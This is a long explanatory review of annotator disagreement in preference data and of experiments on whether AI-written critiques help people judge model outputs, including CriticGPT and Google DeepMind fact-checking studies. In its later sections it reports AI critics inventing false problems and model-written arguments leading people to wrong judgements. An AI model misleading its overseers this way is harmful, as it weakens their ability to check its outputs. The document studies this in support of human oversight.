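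Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. By that definition, the guidelines partly determine what counts as an error. If the guidelines had required annotators to prefer answers that behave like the real program, Ana's label would be an error even with her original reason. Xu and colleagues concede that telling errors from legitimate differences is still hard in practice.

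### Letting annotators argue

One way to use reasons is to show them to people who disagree. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tried this in *MicroTalk* with crowd workers who had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were fussy; for instance, a national official counted as having lived in the country, but working in a place was not enough to count as having lived there.

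In MicroTalk, a worker first answers the question, then explains the answer in a text box if nobody has yet defended it. If an earlier worker has defended the opposite answer, the new worker reads that argument and can switch answers. For a sentence that mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", a poor explanation was just "He was president." A good explanation was that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, so the rule about national officials applies.

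Workers who only gave answers were right 59 percent of the time. A second group explained each answer and then read an opposing argument, and their final answers were right 71 percent of the time. Their initial answers were already right 66 percent of the time, so more than half of the gain came before anyone changed their mind.

That 7-point gain is some evidence that explaining a judgement in one's own words can improve it, at least when the question has a right answer. But the gain may have other causes. These workers had also read opposing arguments about earlier sentences, which may have taught them the rules, and Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that different kinds of workers completed the two versions.

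With the same budget per question, the full system did better still, reaching 84 percent, against 64 percent for the best method of combining plain answers and 58 percent for a simple majority. Workers took a median of 25 minutes instead of 15 to get through twenty sentences. But the result depended on keeping only "discerning workers", whose explanations on practice questions scored as more complex on a readability formula. Anyone can now get complex explanations from a chatbot, so this filter would probably work less well today.

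*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single opposing argument with a live conversation. The software paired workers who had given different answers and let them chat until they agreed or gave up. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and practise recognising good arguments. On largely the same sentences, their accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers using a re-creation of MicroTalk. Each conversation took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, while reading one opposing argument and reconsidering took about 14 seconds.

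### Truth or persuasion?

If people switch to whichever answer has the better-written argument, sharing arguments will produce agreement without making the labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues found some evidence of this. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered did not make them more likely to be right.

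The researchers, as experts, also wrote some arguments themselves and compared them with workers' arguments. Workers changed their answer 46 percent of the time after reading an expert's argument and 20 percent of the time after reading another worker's. The share of these changes that were to the right answer was about the same in both groups. Final accuracy was 80 percent with expert arguments and 71 percent with workers' arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

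Another weakness was that the right answer to every test question was "true". Drapeau and colleagues looked for the hardest sentences, and all 20 they used supported the claim that the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if they understood the rules no better.

Cicero's second task gives a better idea of when arguments lead people to the truth. Twelve workers solved word puzzles in which they had to find a word related to one list of clues but not to another. In a practice puzzle, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", and the answer had to go with "suit" or "tie" but not with "corporation" or "speed". Someone who chose "knot" may have forgotten that a knot is a unit of speed. Once a partner points this out, it is hard to deny, and the answer has to be "card". Accuracy on these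 puzzles rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. There was no comparison group, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

People could check the arguments about these puzzles themselves, so the persuasive argument was usually the correct one. Two preference annotators can likewise check a claim that a response ignored an instruction, but not a claim about a drug dosage that neither of them knows.

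Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to find out why people changed their answers. In the puzzles, 55 percent of changes came from being convinced by an argument, 28 percent from agreeing on what a word or concept meant, and 17 percent from learning the rules of the task. For the sentences about where people had lived, the figures were 79, 3 and 18 percent. If a developer found that people often changed their answers because they had learned the rules, that would suggest the instructions are unclear.

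Both systems tested only questions with one right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) criticise earlier work, including MicroTalk, for assuming that people can resolve every disagreement. If Ana and Ben used Cicero, one of them might give in, and the system would count their agreement as a success even though it had erased a real difference of opinion. Cicero does let workers end a conversation by reporting that they can't agree, and for preference data that report may be more useful than a forced consensus.

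### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure that does not push annotators towards one answer. They used natural language inference, in which annotators read a passage and a statement and decide whether the passage makes the statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). People often disagree about these labels, and the 500 items came from a collection known for such disagreement.

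Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, labelled every item. They could give more than one label but had to explain each in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each made sense as a reason for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Otherwise the label stood, even when it conflicted with another label that also stood.

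One passage suggested that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and four annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral" because the passage doesn't give a maximum price, and everyone accepted their explanations. The third chose "entailment", but all four, including the third, later rejected the explanation for it. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the passage says cents, not $5. Two of the other three accepted this reasoning, but the fourth annotator later rejected it. Under the rule, both "entailment" and "contradiction" were errors.

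| Labels kept | Explanations | Different labels per item | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Author still accepted the explanation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Most other annotators accepted it | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The agreement figures use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The rise to 0.69 is partly circular because it comes from keeping the labels that other annotators approved of, much as HelpSteer2-Preference kept the scores closest to each other. The rise to 0.50 is more informative because authors judged only their own work. They no longer accepted 221 of their own explanations, but many items still had two or more labels that their authors defended, so disagreement remained after the errors were removed.

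Estimates of annotator error depend heavily on who decides what an error is. In a later analysis, *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divided the disagreement in this dataset into item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, momentary lapses and personal readings. When they treated any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. Part of this increase comes from the method, because they identified ambiguous items from the same annotations. When they instead counted an error only where annotators rejected their own explanation, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Correcting labels to match the consensus would therefore have overwritten many that the annotators still stood by.

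In the second analysis, whether people rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Some annotators may have been more careless. Or some may have been more willing to admit a mistake, in which case a stubborn annotator would seem to make fewer errors than an honest one. The analysis had only four annotators, too few to tell which explanation is right.

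The procedure also leaves some room for persuasion. Annotators could read everyone's explanations for an item before judging their own, so a well-written rival explanation may have persuaded some of them to abandon a defensible label. Keeping the explanations anonymous and not asking for a consensus should reduce this pressure.

### How much do the explanations add?

The simplest way to find mistakes is to look for labels that few people chose. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared this with methods that used the explanations. The annotators had assigned 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of those were errors by the annotators' own later judgement. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted how many of the top 100 were real errors.

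Random guessing would have found about 15. Picking the labels chosen by the fewest of the four annotators found 42, and counting how many other annotators accepted the explanations found 47. So reading the explanations helped, but the labels alone gave most of the benefit. Using the votes of 100 crowd workers on the same items found only 35, which suggests that a few trained people can be more useful than a large crowd. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found 46 after reading the explanations.

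The method takes a lot of time. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of combined work per item. *EVADE (2025)* explores whether language models could generate and check the explanations instead.

Explanations can also show what kind of disagreement a developer is dealing with. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations from this dataset and a similar one into eight types of reasoning, such as background knowledge or the absence of a detail from the passage. In one example, two annotators both based their labels on something the passage did not mention, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They seem to have understood the passage the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean. Clearer instructions could fix that, but would not fix a real difference of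 opinion.

Annotators also sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. When all four annotators in the *VariErr* data agreed on a label, the overlap between their types of reasoning was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they split across three labels, it was still 0.50. Agreement on a label is therefore weak evidence that people understood an item in the same way.

Annotators also had their own habits. In the second dataset, one person relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54 percent of explanations, while two others did so in 20 and 16 percent. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether software could recognise the four *VariErr* annotators from their labels and explanations. Given one example, it identified the right person 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Given the average of 50 examples,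 it was right 96 percent of the time. The annotators were evidently not answering at random, but a consistent habit can still be a mistake, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions will keep making the same error.

### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

Taste matters more in judging chatbot answers than in judging passages and statements, which are simpler. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two sets of preference annotations. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39 percent. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in about 12,000 pairs, and their scores conflicted in 24 percent. These figures leave out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent.

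The researchers then sampled pairs with disagreements and judged what had caused them. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
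| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They also found that ordinary reward models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. If that conclusion is right, treating the minority's labels as noise trains a model to favor one group's taste as if it were correct.

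The evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and did not use the annotators' own reasons. For example, a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Annotators may have disagreed about these answers because of length, but one may have chosen the long answer for a particular piece of advice, and another may have rejected it without reading to the end. Many pairs on which annotators agree also differ in length. The three researchers who classified the causes agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

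Xu and colleagues cite the same study as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. That doesn't follow from the table, because its last row counts disagreements over errors in the answers rather than annotators' mistakes. An annotator can misread an error-free answer, or click the wrong one in a pair that differs mainly in formatting, so the share of disagreements due to annotators' mistakes could be higher or lower than a quarter.

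The annotators' reasons would help tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. Those who disagreed about the necklaces might have written "too long" and "more thorough", which would support Zhang and colleagues' reading. If one had written "the second answer doesn't mention silver" when it did, that would be a mistake. The written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference could partly test these categories, but nobody seems to have used them for this.

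### When there is no preference to explain

All this assumes that annotators have a preference to explain, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. In PRISM, one of the datasets they studied, one person scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100. They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of essentially the same request. When the researchers considered two prompts equivalent, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases.

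The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that in 25 the person had no real attitude, usually because the exchange was too trivial. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced at first and evasive later. A one-line reason for each score would have tested that guess. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

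These inconsistencies can change what a model learns. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The verdicts flipped because less consistent annotators were more lenient, with the less consistent half giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements bias the data towards permissiveness. But part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Filtering for consistency might therefore remove lenient or discriminating people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

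A written reason would sometimes have shown which of these people had no preference. A few HelpSteer2-Preference annotators, for instance, used their justification to declare a tie. A reason such as "no real difference" is good evidence that the annotator had no preference or only a very weak one, because they had no obvious motive to make it up.

A convincing reason is weak evidence that the preference was real. In Wu's experiment, most people readily justified an answer they had not chosen. A person who gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 50 points could explain that it was polite but generic. That would be true of the greeting, but a developer couldn't infer from it whether the same person would give the greeting 50 points next week.

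The second round in *VariErr* would not reveal when an annotator has no stable preference. In that round, annotators judge whether an explanation makes sense for its label, which works well when the explanation has to follow from a passage. But "I prefer this one because it is friendlier" will nearly always make sense, even to an annotator who would now choose the other answer. To find these cases, a developer would have to hide the annotator's old choice and reason and ask them to choose again.

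Reasons picked from a menu are probably even less informative. In their mouse-tracking study, de Langis and colleagues had annotators choose the more helpful of two answers and then select "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" or "other" as their reason. Annotators who selected "more helpful" were therefore only repeating the question. The link between the reason selected and whether annotators agreed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because it was not corrected for the many other relationships they examined.

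Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed with others significantly more often (p = 0.002). De Langis and colleagues interpret this behaviour as indecision, but it could also mean that the pair was hard and the annotator was being careful, so it would be a mistake to discard these labels automatically. A developer could instead use the behaviour to decide which pairs to show again later, since it is harder to fake than a written reason.

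An unstable choice can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses answer A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. The problem is a form that makes a weak or missing preference look firm. Because HelpSteer2-Preference left out ties, someone who saw no difference had to invent a choice and then a reason for it. The *VariErr* annotators could answer "I don't know", and they did so 331 times in the first round.

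## Do AI-written critiques help annotators find faults they would miss?

People find more faults in an answer, including deliberately planted ones, when they see a model's critique of it. It is much less clear that critiques help them choose the better of two answers. OpenAI tested this in two of its studies, and model-written critiques made no reliable difference in either.

### Eight critiques of a summary

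In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries. Labellers, who were contractors OpenAI paid by the hour, saw a question about one aspect of a text and a summary that answered it. They then wrote down as many faults in the summary as they could find and rated it from 1 to 7. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

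Labellers with assistance also saw critiques from a language model trained on critiques by the same pool of people. The model wrote eight critiques of each summary, and the software removed duplicates and ranked the rest by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Labellers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3 percent of those they adopted.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and a person wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden flaw. Six labellers worked on each question, and each saw a different combination of summary and assistance.

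On the model's own summaries, labellers found faults in 54 percent of cases without AI-written critiques and 78 percent with them. Their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 when they had critiques. The critiques barely changed how long they took. In an earlier trial, labellers spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary with either no critiques or eight, but they found an average of 0.74 faults with none and 1.31 with eight.

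The average rating probably fell almost entirely because fewer summaries got a perfect 7, not because labellers judged flawed summaries more harshly. When OpenAI collected critiques for training, it required at least one critique for any rating below 7. If the same rule applied here, every summary without a reported fault got a 7, and the others averaged about 4.4 without assistance and 4.3 with it. This matters for preference annotation because an annotator may still prefer the same answer when both answers in a pair lose their perfect scores.

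Most of the additional faults were minor, and most were omissions. For example, one summary said that Noël Oakeshott and her husband had four children. The model wrote several critiques saying that the summary left out the children's names, and a labeller marked them as helpful. The critiques are fair, but such an omission would rarely decide which of two summaries is better. Labellers with assistance also found more major and critical faults, and somewhat more inaccuracies.

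Labellers who see AI-written critiques may adopt some that are wrong. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had hidden in each one and to judge whether the labellers' other critiques were valid. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time without assistance and 45 percent with it, so they still missed more than half. The writers accepted 73 percent of critiques from unassisted labellers and 71 percent from assisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the ones people found by themselves.

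People's critiques were helpful more often than the model's, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that these summaries are not difficult for people to judge. The labellers could probably have found most of the missed faults themselves, but their instructions were to read only as much of the text as they needed. A critic less capable than the annotator can therefore still be useful if its critique covers something the annotator skipped.

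### Planting bugs to train a critic

Code is harder to check than a summary. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find errors in programs that ChatGPT had written. This training requires people to judge which critiques are good, but a person who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily tell whether a critique identifies them.

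The researchers solved this by having contractors add subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to create several separate empty lists, but the edited version created several references to the same list, so a change to one would change them all. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and made the bug subtler if the critic kept finding it.

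The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited program, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated each on whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, or included trivial complaints or invented problems, and on its overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic by RLHF.

CriticGPT also used a search step. It generated 28 critiques of each program and chose among them using the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage the critique commented on. Raising the bonus produced critiques that caught more bugs but also made more false claims.

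CriticGPT's review of a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir" shows both effects. The program checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT found this real security hole, but it also warned that opening files only for reading could cause problems, although the request didn't call for any other kind of access.

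### How the critic, the contractors and the teams compared

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique. When other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80 percent of the time.

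McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the relevant software libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

CriticGPT's lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. These bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, partly because the researchers took them from cases where a person had already noticed a clear problem. That selection favours people, while the planted bugs favour CriticGPT because they resemble the ones it trained on. On bugs that nobody has noticed, contractors could therefore prefer its critiques more or less than 63 percent of the time.

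The researchers also paired contractors with CriticGPT by filling in the review form with its comments beforehand. The contractors mostly kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

On ChatGPT's own bugs, the teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. The contractors seem mainly to have removed some of CriticGPT's false claims, without finding many bugs it had missed.

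OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it about 60 percent of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the aided person's critique in that share of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how many bugs people caught or how often they were right. On the same bugs, contractors preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to those by unaided people in 62.8 percent of comparisons, so adding a person brought no visible gain by this measure.

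### Rechecking "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, that person said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

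The difference between 24 and 6 percent probably overstates the effect of reading a critique. Reviewers saw critiques only for answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably more likely to be flawed. There was also no answer key, so a reviewer who believed a false critique would have counted as a success. The section *Do annotators follow AI-written critiques that are wrong?* covers that risk.

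Reviewing every answer rated flawless a second time would be expensive, so a developer who wants to recheck old labels can use a critic to choose where to start. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers caught more problems when they began with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest.

### When everyone knows about the bug

The same study provides direct evidence that accurate text can raise agreement between annotators. When contractors compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique had caught that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

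The description of the bug gave contractors a shared standard, much as a list of five qualities did for the annotators in Quan's experiment on creative writing. It was also correct, because its writer had inserted the bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the higher agreement made the labels more useful for training. Critics trained only on unedited code, without descriptions of known bugs, did much worse.

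But the contractors agreed about critiques, not about which of two programs was better. The two sets of code also differed in other ways. Planted bugs tend to be more severe, and a severe bug may make any comparison easier. A critic's claims may also be false, and if every annotator read the same false description, they might agree just as often and all be wrong.

### Choosing between two answers

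Finding more faults in two answers doesn't always improve the choice between them. Suppose an annotator rightly prefers answer A, but a critic points out a small omission in A and overlooks a serious error in B. If the annotator then switches to B, the label becomes wrong even though the annotator has found one more real fault. McAleese and colleagues say they assume that catching more bugs will lead to better training data, because testing this by training a separate model on each kind of data would have been too expensive.

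Both research teams also ran smaller tests of whether critiques help people choose the better answer. Saunders and colleagues started with these comparisons before they turned to counting faults. They used the combined judgement of five unaided people as the answer key and checked whether critiques brought one person's choices closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while those written by the model produced a small one that could have been chance. Critiques made comparisons faster, but the researchers dropped the experiment because detecting any effect on accuracy took too much labelling.

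This test may have underestimated the critic. Five unaided people can all miss the same error, and someone who avoided it because of a critique would then have been marked wrong. But the same answer key showed a benefit from human critiques, so it could detect one.

McAleese and colleagues had a better answer key because they used official tests for difficult, competition-style programming problems. They paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly help the contractors.

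The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak. They had generated many solutions to each problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but the critic critiqued each solution only once and often missed the bug. It was also an early version without the search step. The result is weak evidence about what a better critic could do, and the researchers expected that a sufficiently capable one would show a benefit. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the experiment is well worth repeating.

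### People, models and both together

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared labels from people, models and the two together. They were building a collection of 26 million preference pairs for training reward models. Part of it was a "gold" set that human annotators had labelled under a strict protocol. The researchers relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured how often each method matched the original labels.

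| Who labelled the pairs again | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The researchers classed a pair as objective if they considered its label uncontroversial. Most of these pairs were about facts, mathematics or code. Pairs on which people might reasonably disagree were classed as subjective.

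These percentages measure agreement with the original labels, and nobody independently judged which labels were correct. The people who made the original labels could also consult language models, and for each pair they had seen a guideline that began as a model's draft. Combining people with models was therefore closer to how the original labels were made, so doing so would match them more often even if it were no more accurate. The method in the last row had a further advantage because it gave the models similar pairs from the gold set, along with their labels.

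Adding models to people raised the match with the answer key by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs. This fits the idea that a model helps most when there is something to look up or check, but the answer key is too compromised for this result to be strong evidence.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this circularity because it judged the labels by how well reward models trained on them performed. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores across several benchmarks, which are standard tests with their own labels. The starting model scored 71.0.

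The annotators raised this to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer should contain and how to judge that pair. Under the full protocol, they could also use search engines and language models, and the score reached 74.2. They had to search the web for questions of fact, and for code they had a language model run the program.

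The 0.7-point improvement from the notes might not be real, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 2.1-point improvement from the full protocol is more likely to be real. But the protocol added search engines and language models together, so the language models may have contributed little to it. One of the benchmarks also relies on GPT-4 ratings that people then checked, and labels made with a model's help might fit that benchmark better without being closer to what people want.

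This help also differed from a critique because the annotators in Liu and colleagues' study could ask a tool a specific question and run the code. OpenAI's labellers and contractors received a list of complaints they hadn't asked for, and had to work out which ones were true. That difference may explain the full protocol's better result, since annotators could run a program to find out whether it worked instead of having to judge a critique's claim that it didn't.

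### Newer critics

The 2022 and 2024 results no longer reflect what AI critics can do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT at OpenAI, based on GPT-5 models. CriticGPT commented on short programs, while the newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, this access led to more critical bugs caught and fewer false alarms.

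OpenAI also changed what it wanted from a critic. A reviewer that flags every possible problem wastes people's time, and they stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept that it will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and give a formula for when a comment is worth showing:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* the effort it saves if it is, *V* the effort of checking it and *F* the harm of a false alarm. A higher result means a more useful comment. Suppose a correct comment saves ten minutes, checking any comment takes three, and a false alarm wastes another five. A critic that is right 80 percent of the time then saves an average of four minutes per comment, while one that is right 40 percent of the time wastes two.

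The same reasoning applies to preference annotation, where the annotator has to check each claim. A false alarm may do more harm there, because an annotator who believes it could record the wrong preference. For automatic checks during training, which no person has to read, Trębacz and colleagues instead accept more false alarms to catch more errors. A critic developed for one purpose may therefore work poorly for the other.

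Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This is better evidence that the comments are useful than a preference for one critique over another, because the programmers acted on what they read. It doesn't prove that the comments were right, since a programmer may change harmless code to satisfy a reviewer. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

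Other recent projects also use models to direct people's attention, and they have the same limitation. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that models had flagged in the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. To save time, they looked only at runs with at least one flagged error. This measures how often the flags are correct, but annotators never see the errors in runs where no model flagged any.

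People also overlook a lot, and checking their work doesn't always catch it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini's answers to help re-examine 100 research-paper annotations that had passed quality control. It found that 26 percent were wrong, often because the annotator had missed a fine detail in the paper. The questions were about what a paper contains, so a second look could settle most of them.

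Annotators don't always change a label when they notice what a model has found. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's judgements and could then revise their ratings. When the AI's judgement was correct, they changed only 17 percent of their ratings. Some had presumably agreed with it from the start. But the experts often recognised a faulty judgement without changing their own rating, so a developer can't tell how many labels have improved by counting the faults people notice.

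## Do annotators follow AI-written critiques that are wrong?

People often follow an AI's advice when it is wrong, even after repeated warnings that it might be. AI critics do make false claims, such as the bugs that CriticGPT invented. A verdict with an argument behind it misleads people more than the evidence alone. The main experiments did not ask people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, so they apply to preference annotation only by analogy.

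*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. An answer's average rating rose when a language model had argued for it and fell when the model had argued against it. People need little help with common-sense questions, so a critique of unfamiliar material could plausibly sway them more.

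### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an assistant's wrong advice and so judging worse than one would have unaided. Under-reliance means failing to use advice that is right. Researchers measure them by separating the items the assistant got right from those it got wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count any wrong judgement as under-reliance if the assistant was right about that item. For over-reliance, they check whether people did worse with the assistant than without it on the items it got wrong. They compare against unaided people because assistants often err on hard items, which people might have got wrong anyway.

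Suppose annotators judge 100 items, and the assistant is right about 80 of them.

| | Correct when the assistant is right (80 items) | Correct when the assistant is wrong (20 items) | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70% |
| With the assistant | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 80% |

With AI assistance, annotators' average accuracy rises by ten points, but their accuracy on cases where the assistant is wrong falls by thirty. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described this problem in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, saying that the overall improvement looks promising until the experimenter separately examines the cases where the model was wrong.

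The ten-point gain also shrinks if a developer takes a majority vote, because voting corrects scattered mistakes much better than mistakes that most annotators share. With five annotators per item who otherwise err independently, the unaided majority would be right about 84 percent of the time. The assisted majority would be right on 99 percent of the items the assistant got right but only 32 percent of those it got wrong, or about 86 percent overall.

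OpenAI found that, on average, critiques had no reliable effect on people's choices between two answers. This could mean that people ignored the critiques, or that the good ones helped about as much as the bad ones hurt.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether individual sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. The participants had no special skill in fact-checking but could search the web. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users. A typical one would be that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

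The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

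The assistant alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for a single unaided person. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 percent. A developer would want people to judge these sentences, so the researchers used them to test which kind of help works. They compared ten groups of about 70 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's report.

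| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
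| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

"Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group. The 45 percent is an inference from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8 percent. That overall figure is close to the unaided group's 67.3 percent because quotations, reasoning and a verdict together helped a great deal when the verdict was right and did serious harm when it was wrong. This happened even though the screen warned people that the report could be misleading and the tutorial had told them to be critical of it.

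Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3 percent. They also seem to have helped slightly when the assistant's verdict, which this group never saw, was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may sometimes have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They concede that their measure can't detect this, because it depends only on whether the verdict was right. The result therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading quotations.

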